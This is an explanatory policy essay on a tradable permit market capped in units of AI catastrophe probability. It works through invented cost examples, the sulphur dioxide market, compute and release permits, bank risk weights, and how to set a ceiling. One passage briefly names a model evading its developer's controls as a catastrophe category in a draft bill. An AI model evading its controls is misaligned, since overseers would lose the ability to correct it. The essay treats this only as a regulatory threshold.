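# Designing a Tradable Permit Market in Units of Catastrophe Probability

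## How a permit market works, and what changes when the unit is a probability

A tradable permit market, or cap-and-trade system, limits a harmful activity by fixing its total and letting the people responsible buy and sell shares of that total. Governments have mostly used these markets to limit air pollution. A regulator decides how many tons of a gas a group of power plants may release in a year and issues that many one-ton permits. After the year ends, each plant must surrender (hand back) enough permits to cover what it released. A plant without enough permits pays a fine. Before then, an owner who can cut emissions cheaply can release less than its permits allow and sell the spare ones to an owner for whom cutting is expensive. These trades don't change the total the regulator set.

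In principle, a regulator could use the same method on the risk that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. It would set a ceiling on the annual probability of such a catastrophe (which the law would have to define) and divide that ceiling into permits. Each permit would let a developer, a company that builds and runs advanced AI systems, impose a one-in-a-million (10^-6) chance of causing the catastrophe that year. The number of permits a developer needs would depend on its official estimate, the probability that the regulator assigns to its systems. No such market exists. Recent proposals for AI permits use units other than probability, such as the computing power permits that Christoph describes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. An older blog post, *Risk Contracts*, sketched tradable budgets for the chance of destroying the world, but each holder,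 rather than a regulator, would estimate its own risk.

The idea of a permit market dates from the 1960s, when Dales (1968) proposed markets in pollution rights in *Pollution, Property and Prices* after studying pollution in the Great Lakes. The textbook remedy at the time was a tax equal to the damage done by each extra unit of pollution. As Berta (2020) recounts in *Efficiency Without Optimality*, Dales thought this tax unworkable because nobody could measure the damage. He proposed that government choose a tolerable level of pollution on political grounds and issue rights to match. The price would come from trading, so "no person, or agency, has to set the price". Dales expected trading to reach the chosen level at the lowest total cost, and Montgomery (1972) later proved this in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*.

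### Four developers under one ceiling

A small example shows why trade lowers the cost. Nobody knows what it would cost an AI developer to remove a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so all the figures are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic.

Without regulation, four developers, A, B, C and D, would each impose 50 permits' worth of risk, or 200 in total, since the example simply adds the risks together. The regulator sets the ceiling at 100 permits, which is 100 × 10^-6, or 1 in 10,000 a year, so the developers must cut 100 between them. Each developer's marginal cost is the cost of lowering its official estimate by one more permit. For A and B, the marginal cost in millions of dollars equals the number of permits already cut, so it is $10 million after ten permits and $50 million after fifty. For C and D, it is four times the number cut. Adding up the marginal costs gives the total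 cost of cutting q permits, which in millions of dollars is q²/2 for A or B and 2q² for C or D.

Suppose the regulator allows no trading and orders each developer to cut 25 permits' worth of risk. A and B spend $312.5 million each and C and D spend $1.25 billion each, for a total of $3.125 billion. Cutting one more permit's worth would cost A about $25 million, while cutting one fewer would save C about $100 million. If C buys a permit from A at any price between those two figures, both are better off and total risk is unchanged. The trade also narrows the gap between their marginal costs, because A's next cut is more expensive and C has dropped its most expensive one. Trading remains worthwhile until marginal costs are equal.

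The ceiling determines the price at which that happens. At a price of P million dollars, A and B each cut P permits, because every cut up to that point costs less than buying a permit. C and D each cut P/4. The four cuts must total 100, so 2.5P = 100 and the price is $40 million.

| Developer | Equal cuts: permits cut | Equal cuts: cost ($ million) | Trading: permits cut | Trading: cost of cuts ($ million) | Trading: permits surrendered |
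|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 312.5 | 40 | 800 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 312.5 | 40 | 800 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 1,250 | 10 | 200 | 40 |
| D | 25 | 1,250 | 10 | 200 | 40 |
| All four | 100 | 3,125 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |

Trading lowers the bill to $2.0 billion, a saving of 36 percent, with the same official total of risk. If the regulator had given each developer 25 free permits, A would sell 15 of them for $600 million, and its net cost would be $200 million instead of the $312.5 million that equal cuts would have cost. C would pay $600 million for 15 permits and $200 million for its own cuts, a total of $800 million instead of $1.25 billion. If the regulator auctioned all 100 permits, the developers would pay it $4 billion on top of the cost of the cuts, but the permit price and the cuts would be the same. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012) says that in such markets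 generally, the final pattern does not depend on who held the permits at the start, as long as trading costs are not a serious obstacle.

Montgomery's result generalises this reasoning to any set of developers. Their combined cost of making the required cuts is lowest when every developer's marginal cost equals the Lagrange multiplier on the ceiling, which is the extra cost of tightening the ceiling by one unit. In the example, the multiplier is 100/(1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼) = 40, so lowering the ceiling from 100 permits to 99 would add about $40 million to the total cost. A developer that can buy or sell permits at a market price maximises its profit by bringing its marginal cost to that price, so a competitive market reaches the same solution. A regulator that knew all four cost curves could order cuts of 40, 40, 10 and 10 directly. The main argument for a market is that the regulator does not need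 to know them.

Tietenberg (2003) states the result for a perfectly competitive market, where no single buyer or seller can move the price. A market with four developers is far from perfectly competitive.

### What the sulphur dioxide market achieved

In 1990 the US Congress created a large permit market for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that was a main cause of acid rain. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, the market began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units and grew in 2000 to about 3,200, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Plants had to monitor their emissions continuously and paid $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit. Compliance was close to 100 percent. Power-plant emissions fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while generation from coal grew by a quarter.

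Trading was not the only cause of the reductions. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to haul low-sulphur coal east from Wyoming and Montana, and Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to that. Emissions later fell even more steeply, to 0.60 million tons in 2024 according to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025), but by then the market had largely stopped mattering. In 2008 a federal court struck down the rule that would have tightened the cap, and the replacement allowed little trading between states. At the 2012 auction a permit for a ton sold for 56 cents. In *Acid Rain Program Results*, the EPA attributes the long decline to the market, later regulations and a changing energy sector.

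Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates that trading saved between 15 and 90 percent of the cost of conventional regulation. The range is so wide mostly because researchers compared trading with different alternatives. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) is the most useful check because it uses the choices that 761 coal-fired units actually made in 2002. It models what the same units would have spent under a uniform emissions standard with the same total emissions, which is the real-world counterpart of ordering everyone to cut 25. By this comparison, trading saved about $200 million a year, in 1995 dollars, while forecasts for this phase of the programme had ranged from $784 million to $1.92 billion. The $200 million is a lower bound, partly because a single year leaves out the gains from saving permits for later, but the saving still looks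 much smaller than economists had predicted.

Chan and colleagues also found that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than it would have been if every generating unit had kept to its own allocation. Permits covered the same tonnage wherever they were used, but they had moved from units in the thinly populated West to units in the Midwest and East, where a ton did more harm because more people breathed the smoke. Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million, since the two figures cover different sets of plants.

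### What changes when the unit is a probability

The sulphur market's regulator could be wrong about how much a ton of emissions harmed lungs and lakes, but the number of tons could be measured and was hardly in dispute. An official estimate of catastrophe risk, by contrast, is entirely a judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, have no standard method and no historical record behind them. The people who manage AI risk currently mostly avoid such numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they generally set their limits as capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, and do not state a likelihood of harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a deeper difficulty, which is that events must be listed before they can be assigned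 probabilities, and nobody may yet have thought of some of the ways advanced AI could do harm.

Nobody could measure the damage pollution did, so Dales made policy workable by regulating discharges, which an inspector could measure. Denominating permits in probability undoes much of this achievement because it makes the unit of trade a quantity that nobody can measure.

The practical danger is that a developer can pay to lower its estimate without lowering its risk. Suppose that, of the four developers, A and B can make cuts cheaply only because they have found tests and arguments that lower the official figure while leaving their systems as dangerous as before. C's and D's cuts are real. With equal cuts of 25, the true risk is 50 + 50 + 25 + 25 = 150 millionths, which is 50% above the ceiling. With trading, A and B each cut their estimates by 40 and sell the freed permits to C and D, whose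 risk is then 40 millionths each. The true risk is now 180 millionths. The official total is 100 in both cases, and the market still has a $40 million price and apparent savings of $1.125 billion. Trading shifts cuts to wherever the estimate is easiest to lower, so estimates that can be lowered without reducing risk do more harm than they would under a plain quota.

*Risk Contracts*, a post that took carbon permits as its model, gave 5 × 10^-12 as an illustrative budget. One commenter objected that the probability of the world's destruction is harder to measure than carbon dioxide. The post's author replied that an upper bound is enough. He thought that rocket engineers calculate failure rates for their components and add backup electronics until the total is acceptable, and that one could do the same with safeguards on an AI system. Another commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, an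 investment fund that collapsed although its risk models had shown little danger, and argued that people who trust a model take fewer of the risks it covers and more of the risks it omits.

The argument for upper bounds is partly right, because a regulator that overstates every risk will err on the safe side of the ceiling. But the estimates have to be true upper bounds, and the worrying failures of an AI system are the ones missing from the list of components used to make them. Trading also requires the regulator to be similarly cautious about every developer. If it is very cautious about one and only slightly cautious about another, a permit represents a different amount of danger depending on who holds it, much as the danger from a ton of sulphur dioxide depended on whether it was emitted in Wyoming or Ohio.

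Experience will not correct a bad estimate quickly either. Suppose the official total is 1 in 10,000 a year but the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 99.99 percent at the official figure and 99 percent at the true one, so a quiet year is very likely either way. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would need about 70 quiet years to consider the lower one twice as likely as the higher. Showing with 95 percent confidence, from quiet years alone, that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, whereas AI systems change within months. Incidents and near misses provide more information than quiet years, but deciding how far a given near miss should move the probability again requires judgement.

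Ordinary liability law makes companies careful by threatening them with damages after they cause harm. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that an existential catastrophe would leave few or no parties to hold to account, which he calls an extreme case of being "judgment-proof". Even if the courts survived, a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns.

A permit market has an advantage here because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. The regulator can also fine a developer that holds too few permits without waiting for a disaster, since the fine depends on the official estimate. But it cannot collect for an error in that estimate. A developer whose true risk is ten times the official figure never pays for the other nine tenths, because nobody can detect the error in a quiet year and nobody would be left to collect after the worst kind of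 catastrophe. Trout's own proposal, a compulsory government indemnity scheme with fees that rise with risk, also charges in advance. It sets those fees using surveys of experts, including the developers, so it too is only as good as their judgement.

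## What a permit entitles its holder to

A regulator could define a permit as an allowance of computing power, or as the right to release one model, instead of as an amount of risk. Either would be easier to check than a probability. But unless the regulator adjusts for risk, such a permit costs the same for a safe system as for a dangerous one, and adjusting for risk requires an estimate of it.

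### A slice of the yearly risk

In the four-developer example, C surrenders 40 permits, so for one year it may run systems that the regulator rates at 40 millionths in total. It needs another 40 permits to run them the next year. The risk contracts post suggested a budget that would never refill, set at 10^-15 for each person alive in 2016, or about 7.5 millionths for the whole world. One commenter replied that survival restores everything, since someone who plays Russian roulette once and lives hasn't lost a sixth of the future that remains. Yearly permits follow the commenter's reasoning, because the allowance starts afresh each year, but they let risk accumulate. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, kept for a century, allows about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

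The same commenter complained that a budget subtracts probabilities where it should multiply them. Seven turns of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, spun each time, would use up 7/6 of a budget of 1, although the chance of dying is only 72 percent. The author correctly answered that the error is negligible when the probabilities are small. For example, two independent risks of 50 millionths combine to 99.9975 millionths instead of 100.

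The commenter also doubted that anyone needs a budget, because a person who weighs an action's benefit against its danger will already take the right risks. The author replied with the basic argument for a common ceiling, which is that many people acting separately might each accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. The author also wanted sellers to deduct from every transfer the chance that the buyer would break the rules. In a regulated market, the official estimate can account for that chance, because a careless buyer would need more permits to run the same system.

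Verification is the weak point of a permit market. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an undated web page, outlines tradable permits in "delegation risk", the risk of handing tasks to AI systems, measured in dollars a month. It rates direct testing as accurate but incomplete, and developers' own reports as unreliable unless someone checks them. Counts of incidents arrive too late to prevent the harm.

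Some people would regulate risk directly despite this. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls limits on compute and capability imperfect proxies for the real goal, and says the best regime would be a maximum risk level, judged by third-party assessors, if a government can run it well. The paper illustrates this with a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. That limit equals 10,000 permits, a hundred times what the four developers together may impose in a year, and companies could not trade it. The paper favors such a limit because it would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms that use computing power a tenth as efficiently. It also warns that because risk assessment is subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or botch it. A developer can exploit the same subjectivity, as A and B did in the version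 of the example where they lowered only the official figure.

### A compute allowance

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, is much easier to count. As Christoph points out, cloud companies already track it by the GPU-hour (an hour's work by one AI chip). Under the scheme he published in February 2026, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period and issue permits in units of compute. Independent evaluations would inform a risk weight for each developer, which would be lower for those with stronger safeguards and less scope for misuse. So

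permits owed = compute × risk weight.

A run that uses 100 units of compute needs 100 permits if the weight is 1, or 60 if the weight is 0.6. Random audits and escalating penalties would keep developers honest.

Christoph prefers compute because an independent party can verify a physical quantity, whereas judging what a model can do is subjective. The risk weight undoes part of this advantage, because a developer can halve its bill by persuading the evaluators to halve its weight, which may be cheaper than halving its compute. Without the weight, though, the permit would not reflect danger, and Christoph says that compute is not harm.

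Even counting the compute takes some work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could log every job on its chips, convert different chips into one standard unit and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, with an independent auditor checking the result. They want to move compute away from capabilities research without any trading, and they admit that the sorting has many edge cases. If permits had a price, a company would save money each time it classified an edge case as exempt. In their sample disclosure, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research. If only the 64 percent needed permits, the company would relabel a good deal of it as safety work. A company could also hide chips from the log or split a large run into pieces too small to count.

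*AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a permit market on a much larger scale. It recommends a deal in which the United States and China avoid a race to superintelligence, and participating countries limit growth in robot and compute production to a factor of four a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000, so 80 million would be worth about $16 trillion. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, give the limit as one doubling a year and add that the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. The cap is meant to slow an economic explosion as well as reduce danger, and a permit does not indicate how safe the holder's software is. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) classes state-issued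 compute and robot permits among the tools for redistributing income.

A cap on machines also has to define which machines it covers. Home computers and game consoles contain chips that somebody could use to train a model if they had enough of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, the plan would be to cap these chips too, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or cap only the old design and leave the new one unlimited.

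The purpose of a compute cap determines which savings are welcome. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a cap on inference, the computation a finished model performs when it answers users. The cap is meant to cut emissions and to let academics and small companies profit from efficient models, not to prevent catastrophe. A developer that gets the same answers from half the computation serves those aims, so the market should reward it. For a regulator worried about catastrophe, though, the model is just as dangerous as before, and the developer can now run twice as many copies of it under the same cap.

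Bornstein and Bedi's own case study shows how strong this effect could be. American export controls limited the chips available to Chinese developers, and DeepSeek responded by developing methods that matched the performance of leading models at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi offer this as evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency. If they are right, a compute cap set to limit catastrophe would encourage research that makes each permit more dangerous, and the regulator would have to keep shrinking the cap to keep the risk from rising. An inference cap that counted all computation would also count the classifiers that detect misuse against a developer's limit. These classifiers use 4 percent of compute in Larsen and Dean's sample.

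The type of compute the permits cover also makes a large difference. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 operations a year to answer prompts, close to the number needed to train a leading model. A market limited to training runs, like Christoph's, would leave computation on that scale outside the cap.

### A right to release one model

The simplest permit would allow its holder to train or release one advanced model. In an online forum discussion of markets for extinction risk, a commenter considered a rule that only three AIs could be trained each year, with companies bidding for the places. A regulator could run this market without estimating any risks. If all advanced models were about equally dangerous, limiting their number would limit the total danger, even if nobody knew how large it was.

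Developers are not equally dangerous, and the commenter noted that the auction favours whoever expects to earn the most from success, when the places ought to go to whoever is least likely to fail. A company that underestimates the danger will outbid an equally capable rival that takes it seriously. The commenter also considered a voting scheme in which a developer would have to buy at least six "yes" votes from a panel of eleven. This would make unpopular projects more expensive but would not reward panel members for accurate predictions.

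A permit to release a model encourages developers to pack as much as possible into each one, since a large model needs no more permits than a small one. It would also lead companies to keep their most capable systems for internal use, which outsiders can't easily detect. Developers would also call new models updates to avoid needing new permits. A limit on training runs would cover internal models too, but inspectors would have to decide where one run ends and the next begins.

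### The same model under each permit

Suppose a developer plans a model with an official estimate of 50 permits' worth of risk and a training run of 100 compute units. A risk permit costs $40 million, a compute permit $20 million and a release right $2 billion, so the original design costs $2 billion under every scheme. These prices stay fixed while the developer considers three changes. Under the risk-weighted scheme, the evaluators give the original design a weight of 1 and scale the weight with the official estimate, so a model with half the estimated risk has a weight of 0.5.

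| Design | Official estimate (permits) | Compute units | Risk permits ($bn) | Plain compute ($bn) | Risk-weighted compute ($bn) | Release right ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Better safeguards | 30 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Safer method, ten times the compute | 10 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Efficient training, same danger | 50 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

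Better safeguards save the developer $800 million under risk permits or risk-weighted compute, so it would pay up to that much for them. They save it nothing under the other two schemes, though it might still add them out of conscience or fear of lawsuits.

The safer method is the kind of choice Lifland and his co-authors hope for, but the two schemes that respond to risk charge different amounts for it. The official risk estimate falls by four fifths, yet the bill for risk-weighted compute doubles, because the weight falls only to 0.2 while compute rises tenfold. To make the bill match the risk, the evaluators would have to set the weight according to risk per unit of compute, which has fallen by a factor of fifty. The weight would then be 0.02 and the bill $0.4 billion, the same as the cost of the risk permits. In general, if a model has risk r and uses compute C, a weight proportional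 to r/C makes the permits owed proportional to C × r/C = r. A perfectly weighted compute permit is therefore equivalent to a risk permit and just as hard to verify.

Permits for risk-weighted compute are imperfect, but they may still be the better choice for a regulator that distrusts its own risk estimates. A developer that presents flattering evidence still has to pay for its compute, so it can reduce its bill only as far as the lowest available weight allows. Under pure risk permits, the same evidence could reduce the bill to almost nothing.

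All of these savings also depend on the evaluators noticing the improvement. If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw but cannot demonstrate the fix, no scheme lowers its bill.

### How banks handled risk weights

Christoph cites bank capital rules as a case in which regulators already manage the same trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement. The rules have the same form as his formula. The Basel Accord of 1988, an agreement among the banking supervisors of the main industrial countries, required a bank to have capital (money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses) equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 percent, a home mortgage 50 percent and a rich country's government bond zero, so a $100 company loan required $8 of capital and a $100 mortgage required $4.

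The risk categories for bank loans were so crude that a loan to a risky company required the same capital as a loan to a sound one. The risky loan paid more interest, so banks had a reason to keep risky loans and sell sound ones. If AI risk weights came in a few broad bands, developers would have a similar reason to build the most powerful, and perhaps the most dangerous, model that fit within a band.

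In 2004 the supervisors tried to fix this by letting large banks calculate weights with their own models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual German loans to show that banks systematically understated their risks, and that those with more to gain from understating them did it more. In 2017 the supervisors agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard weights.

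A similar floor on AI risk weights would limit the damage from evaluations that understate risk, but it would also reduce the reward for real safety work. With a minimum weight of 0.725, the better safeguards in the table would reduce the bill to $1.45 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Banking supervisors also had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, since enough borrowers default every year for researchers to compare banks' predictions with what happened. If banks understated their risk weights under those conditions, AI developers would probably understate theirs by more.

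### Charging the mean or an upper bound

Calculating how many permits a developer must hold requires a single risk estimate, but an honest regulator will have a range. Suppose the regulator is 90 percent sure that a model's risk is 10 millionths but sees a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw makes it 210 millionths. The mean estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 210 = 30 millionths. The upper bound, defined here as the level the regulator is at least 95 percent sure the risk does not exceed, is 210 millionths. If a permit for one millionth costs $40 million, the developer owes $1.2 billion based on the mean and $8.4 billion based on the upper bound.

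If the aim is to cap the probability of catastrophe, the mean is the right number. Here the mean is 30 millionths, which is the chance that this model causes the catastrophe given everything the regulator knows. It already accounts for the regulator's uncertainty about the true figure. Means can also be added across developers, whereas adding upper bounds generally overstates the total risk, because it is unlikely that every model has a hidden flaw.

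The case for charging on the upper bound is that it gives developers a stronger incentive to test their models. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion before permit costs and a test could reveal whether it has the flaw. If the charge is based on the mean, the developer can skip the test, pay $1.2 billion for permits and make $800 million. If it runs the test, there is a 90 percent chance of a clean result, which lowers the permit bill to $400 million and leaves a profit of $1.6 billion. If the test finds the flaw, the developer shelves the model and earns nothing. Testing therefore gives an expected profit of $1.44 billion, so the developer would pay up to $640 million for the test. If the charge is based on the upper bound, the developer cannot afford to release the model untested, so the test is worth up to $1.44 billion.

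A charge on the mean rewards testing, though less strongly than a charge on the upper bound. But if developers can test in private, it also lets them gain by hiding bad results. A developer that finds the flaw can keep quiet, pay for 30 permits as if it had never tested, and release a model whose risk is 210 millionths. When the charge is the upper bound, a developer that reports nothing pays as much as one that reports the flaw, so it gains nothing by hiding it.

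In the sulphur dioxide market, when a plant's emissions monitor failed, the EPA's rules required substitute readings for the missing data. The more often the monitor had been out of service, the higher these readings were, up to the highest level the plant could plausibly emit. This gave operators good reason to keep their monitors running.

Basing permits on an upper bound penalizes uncertainty more than danger. A well-studied model with a known risk of 60 millionths would need far fewer permits than the untested model in the example, although its expected risk is twice as high. The untested model alone would need more than double the 100 permits in the whole four-developer market. Worse, an upper bound can be below the mean. If there is a 4 percent chance of a flaw that makes the risk 1,000 millionths and a 96 percent chance that the risk is 10 millionths, the 95 percent bound is 10 millionths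 while the mean is 49.6. Catastrophe estimates are likely to look like this, with most of the danger in an improbable case.

A sensible rule would charge the upper bound but never less than the mean, and let the charge fall towards the mean as evidence comes in. The regulator should give credit only for tests that it knew about beforehand and that could have turned out badly. Otherwise the developer will produce more paperwork just to lower its charge. Since these charges overstate the expected risk, the regulator would also need to track the sum of the means, which the ceiling is supposed to limit.

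### Licence or property

The law must define how firmly a holder owns a permit, whatever unit the permit is measured in. When the US Congress created the sulphur dioxide market in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, it defined an allowance as a "limited authorization to emit sulfur dioxide" that "does not constitute a property right". Nothing in the law limits the government's power to cancel or reduce that authorization. Holders could still buy, sell and save allowances, which was enough for an active market. When later rules made the allowances almost worthless, holders had no property claim against the government under the Act.

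This clause matters even more for a risk permit than it did for a sulphur permit. Suppose the four developers have paid $4 billion for their 100 permits when researchers discover a flaw common to most advanced models, and the regulator wants to cancel half of the permits. If permits were property, the US Constitution might oblige the government to compensate the holders. That would cost perhaps $2 billion at the old price, and more if the news had driven the price up. The regulator would then face its largest bill when it most needed to act. If the permits were revocable licences, the developers would bear the loss instead.

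A developer that expects the regulator to cancel permits will pay less for them and hesitate to save them. It may also put off an expensive safety investment whose payoff depends on selling spare permits. Congress's compromise, a permit that courts will protect against theft or a broken sales contract but not against the regulator, suits the risk market fairly well. The law could also define each permit as a share of that year's ceiling instead of a fixed amount, so that a lower ceiling would shrink every holding in proportion.

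The market's designers must also decide which other legal obligations, if any, a permit excuses. Under the Clean Air Act, holding enough allowances did not release a plant from the Act's other requirements. A risk permit could follow that model and leave the developer open to lawsuits and to outright bans on particular uses. Alternatively, it could serve as a defence in court. Bornstein and Bedi describe a similar proposal by Ball (2025), under which AI companies that accept certification by private bodies would be protected from liability when people misuse their products. Such protection would make a permit worth much more to its holder, and a developer whose official estimate understated its risk would pay less for it.

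## Setting the ceiling when the estimates are uncertain

So far the ceiling of 100 permits has been an assumption. To set a real one, a regulator would have to define the catastrophe, choose the period over which to count its probability, and decide how much probability to tolerate. It would then set aside part of that probability for AI systems outside the market and for errors in its own estimates, and issue the rest as permits.

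### Which catastrophe the permits cover

American lawmakers can already work from the definition in California's frontier AI law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It covers single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was circulating a draft federal bill with similar thresholds. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill in November as an early, private draft and one of several competing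 proposals.

Mother Jones criticised the threshold as very high, because the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. But the threshold is very low compared with extinction. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, while the same chance of an attack that kills 50 people amounts to 0.00005 expected deaths.

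A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore be lax for extinction and perhaps impossible to meet for billion-dollar cyberattacks. For extinction, it allows 830,000 expected deaths a year, about 70 percent of the 1.19 million that the World Health Organization attributes to road traffic. For cyberattacks, it would require AI to play almost no part in any that cause such losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and the White House put the cost of a single attack, NotPetya in 2017, at $10 billion. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused losses above $1 billion or widespread deaths. But if AI had even a 1 percent chance of contributing to a billion-dollar attack in a given year, the developers would need 10,000 permits between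 them.

A single market for everything above the threshold would also charge the same price for very unequal harms. One developer could cut its chance of causing a billion-dollar outage by ten in a million and sell the ten permits to another, which could then raise its chance of causing extinction by the same amount. The official total would not change. Measuring permits in expected deaths would prevent this, but extinction would then far outweigh everything else. An attack certain to kill 50 people would need about as many permits as a 6-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

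Two separate ceilings, with no trade between them, would work better. One could cover incidents above the SB 53 threshold, and the other could cover catastrophes that kill, say, more than a tenth of humanity. At the lower threshold, experience can correct the estimates. Suppose the regulator believed that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident was 1 percent when it was actually 20 percent. There would be an 89 percent chance of at least one such incident within ten years, and an incident would give the regulator good reason to revise its estimate. Years without a catastrophe reveal much less about the chance of the larger kind. The ceiling of 1 in 10,000 in the four-developer example makes sense only for these larger catastrophes.

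The law should count every cause of the larger catastrophe. Anthropic's bill names three causes, while the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June also includes automated research and development, on the grounds that it could amplify the other three. If permits covered only listed causes, a developer would not need one for a danger that lawmakers had left out.

The law also needs a baseline, because people might release a deadly virus without help from AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm with AI and subtract the harm expected without it. In a made-up case, ten groups a year each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe unaided. If a model doubles the number of groups and triples each one's chance, the total rises from 10 millionths to 60, and the developer needs 50 permits, one for each added millionth.

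If a new model were compared with those already on sale, a developer that matched a dangerous rival would need almost no permits, and each small step beyond the previous model would look harmless. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that this baseline could easily let the total risk grow exponentially as companies release more models each year.

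### How a yearly ceiling adds up

If the chance of catastrophe is p in every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5 percent.

| Yearly ceiling | Permits | Chance over 50 years | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
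| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 39.5% | 63.4% |

A legislature could start with the long-run risk it would accept and derive the annual limit from that. For a 0.1 percent chance over 50 years, the regulator could issue only 20 permits a year. Starting with a limit for a short period can be misleading. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used a limit of 1 percent per company per month as an illustration, which comes to 11.4 percent a year for each company.

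These figures all assume that the official total is right. Suppose that total is 1 in 10,000 a year, and there is a 90 percent chance that it is right and a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of catastrophe over 50 years is then 0.9 × 0.5 percent + 0.1 × 39.5 percent, or about 4.4 percent, nearly nine times the 0.5 percent that the official total implies. About nine tenths of the 4.4 percent comes from the possibility that the regulator is wrong, so a legislature that debated only whether to issue 100 permits or 80 would neglect most of the risk.

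### Setting aside a share for outsiders and for error

Not all of the probability that a country tolerates can go to the developers in the market. Let T be the tolerated total, U the risk from sources that need no permits, and k the factor by which the regulator thinks its estimates understate the true risk on average. With T and U in millionths,

permits issued = (T − U) / k.

If the legislature tolerates 1 in 4,000 a year, T is 250. With 50 millionths set aside for uncovered sources and a k of 2, the regulator can issue (250 − 50)/2 = 100 permits, as in the four-developer example.

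The uncovered sources would include foreign developers, stolen copies of models, models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and small companies. Anthropic's framework, for example, would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case more of them would come from companies below these limits. If that raised U from 50 to 100, the regulator could issue only 75 permits. If U reached 250, it could issue none, and the developers in the market would have to shut down because of risks from outside it.

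The allowance for error is harder to set. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for three kinds of problem: models that improve after their assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Companies often leave this margin out. Raman and colleagues also want thresholds at "highly conservative levels", with a larger margin for models that anyone can download. They suggest, for instance, setting a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, but neither their proposals nor the code's requirement gives a regulator a value for k.

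The regulator needs a margin if it suspects that its estimates are too low on average, because there are dangers nobody has thought of or because developers choose which evidence to present. Vague estimates alone are not a reason for a margin, since overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out across many systems as long as the regulator uses the mean.

The regulator also has to decide whether to put the margin for uncertainty in the ceiling or in each developer's estimate. If an error could affect every estimate, such as overlooking a kind of attack, the margin belongs in the ceiling. If the doubt concerns one developer's poorly tested model, that developer should need more permits. A regulator that already bases permit requirements on an upper bound for each developer's risk should be careful not to lower the ceiling for the same doubt.

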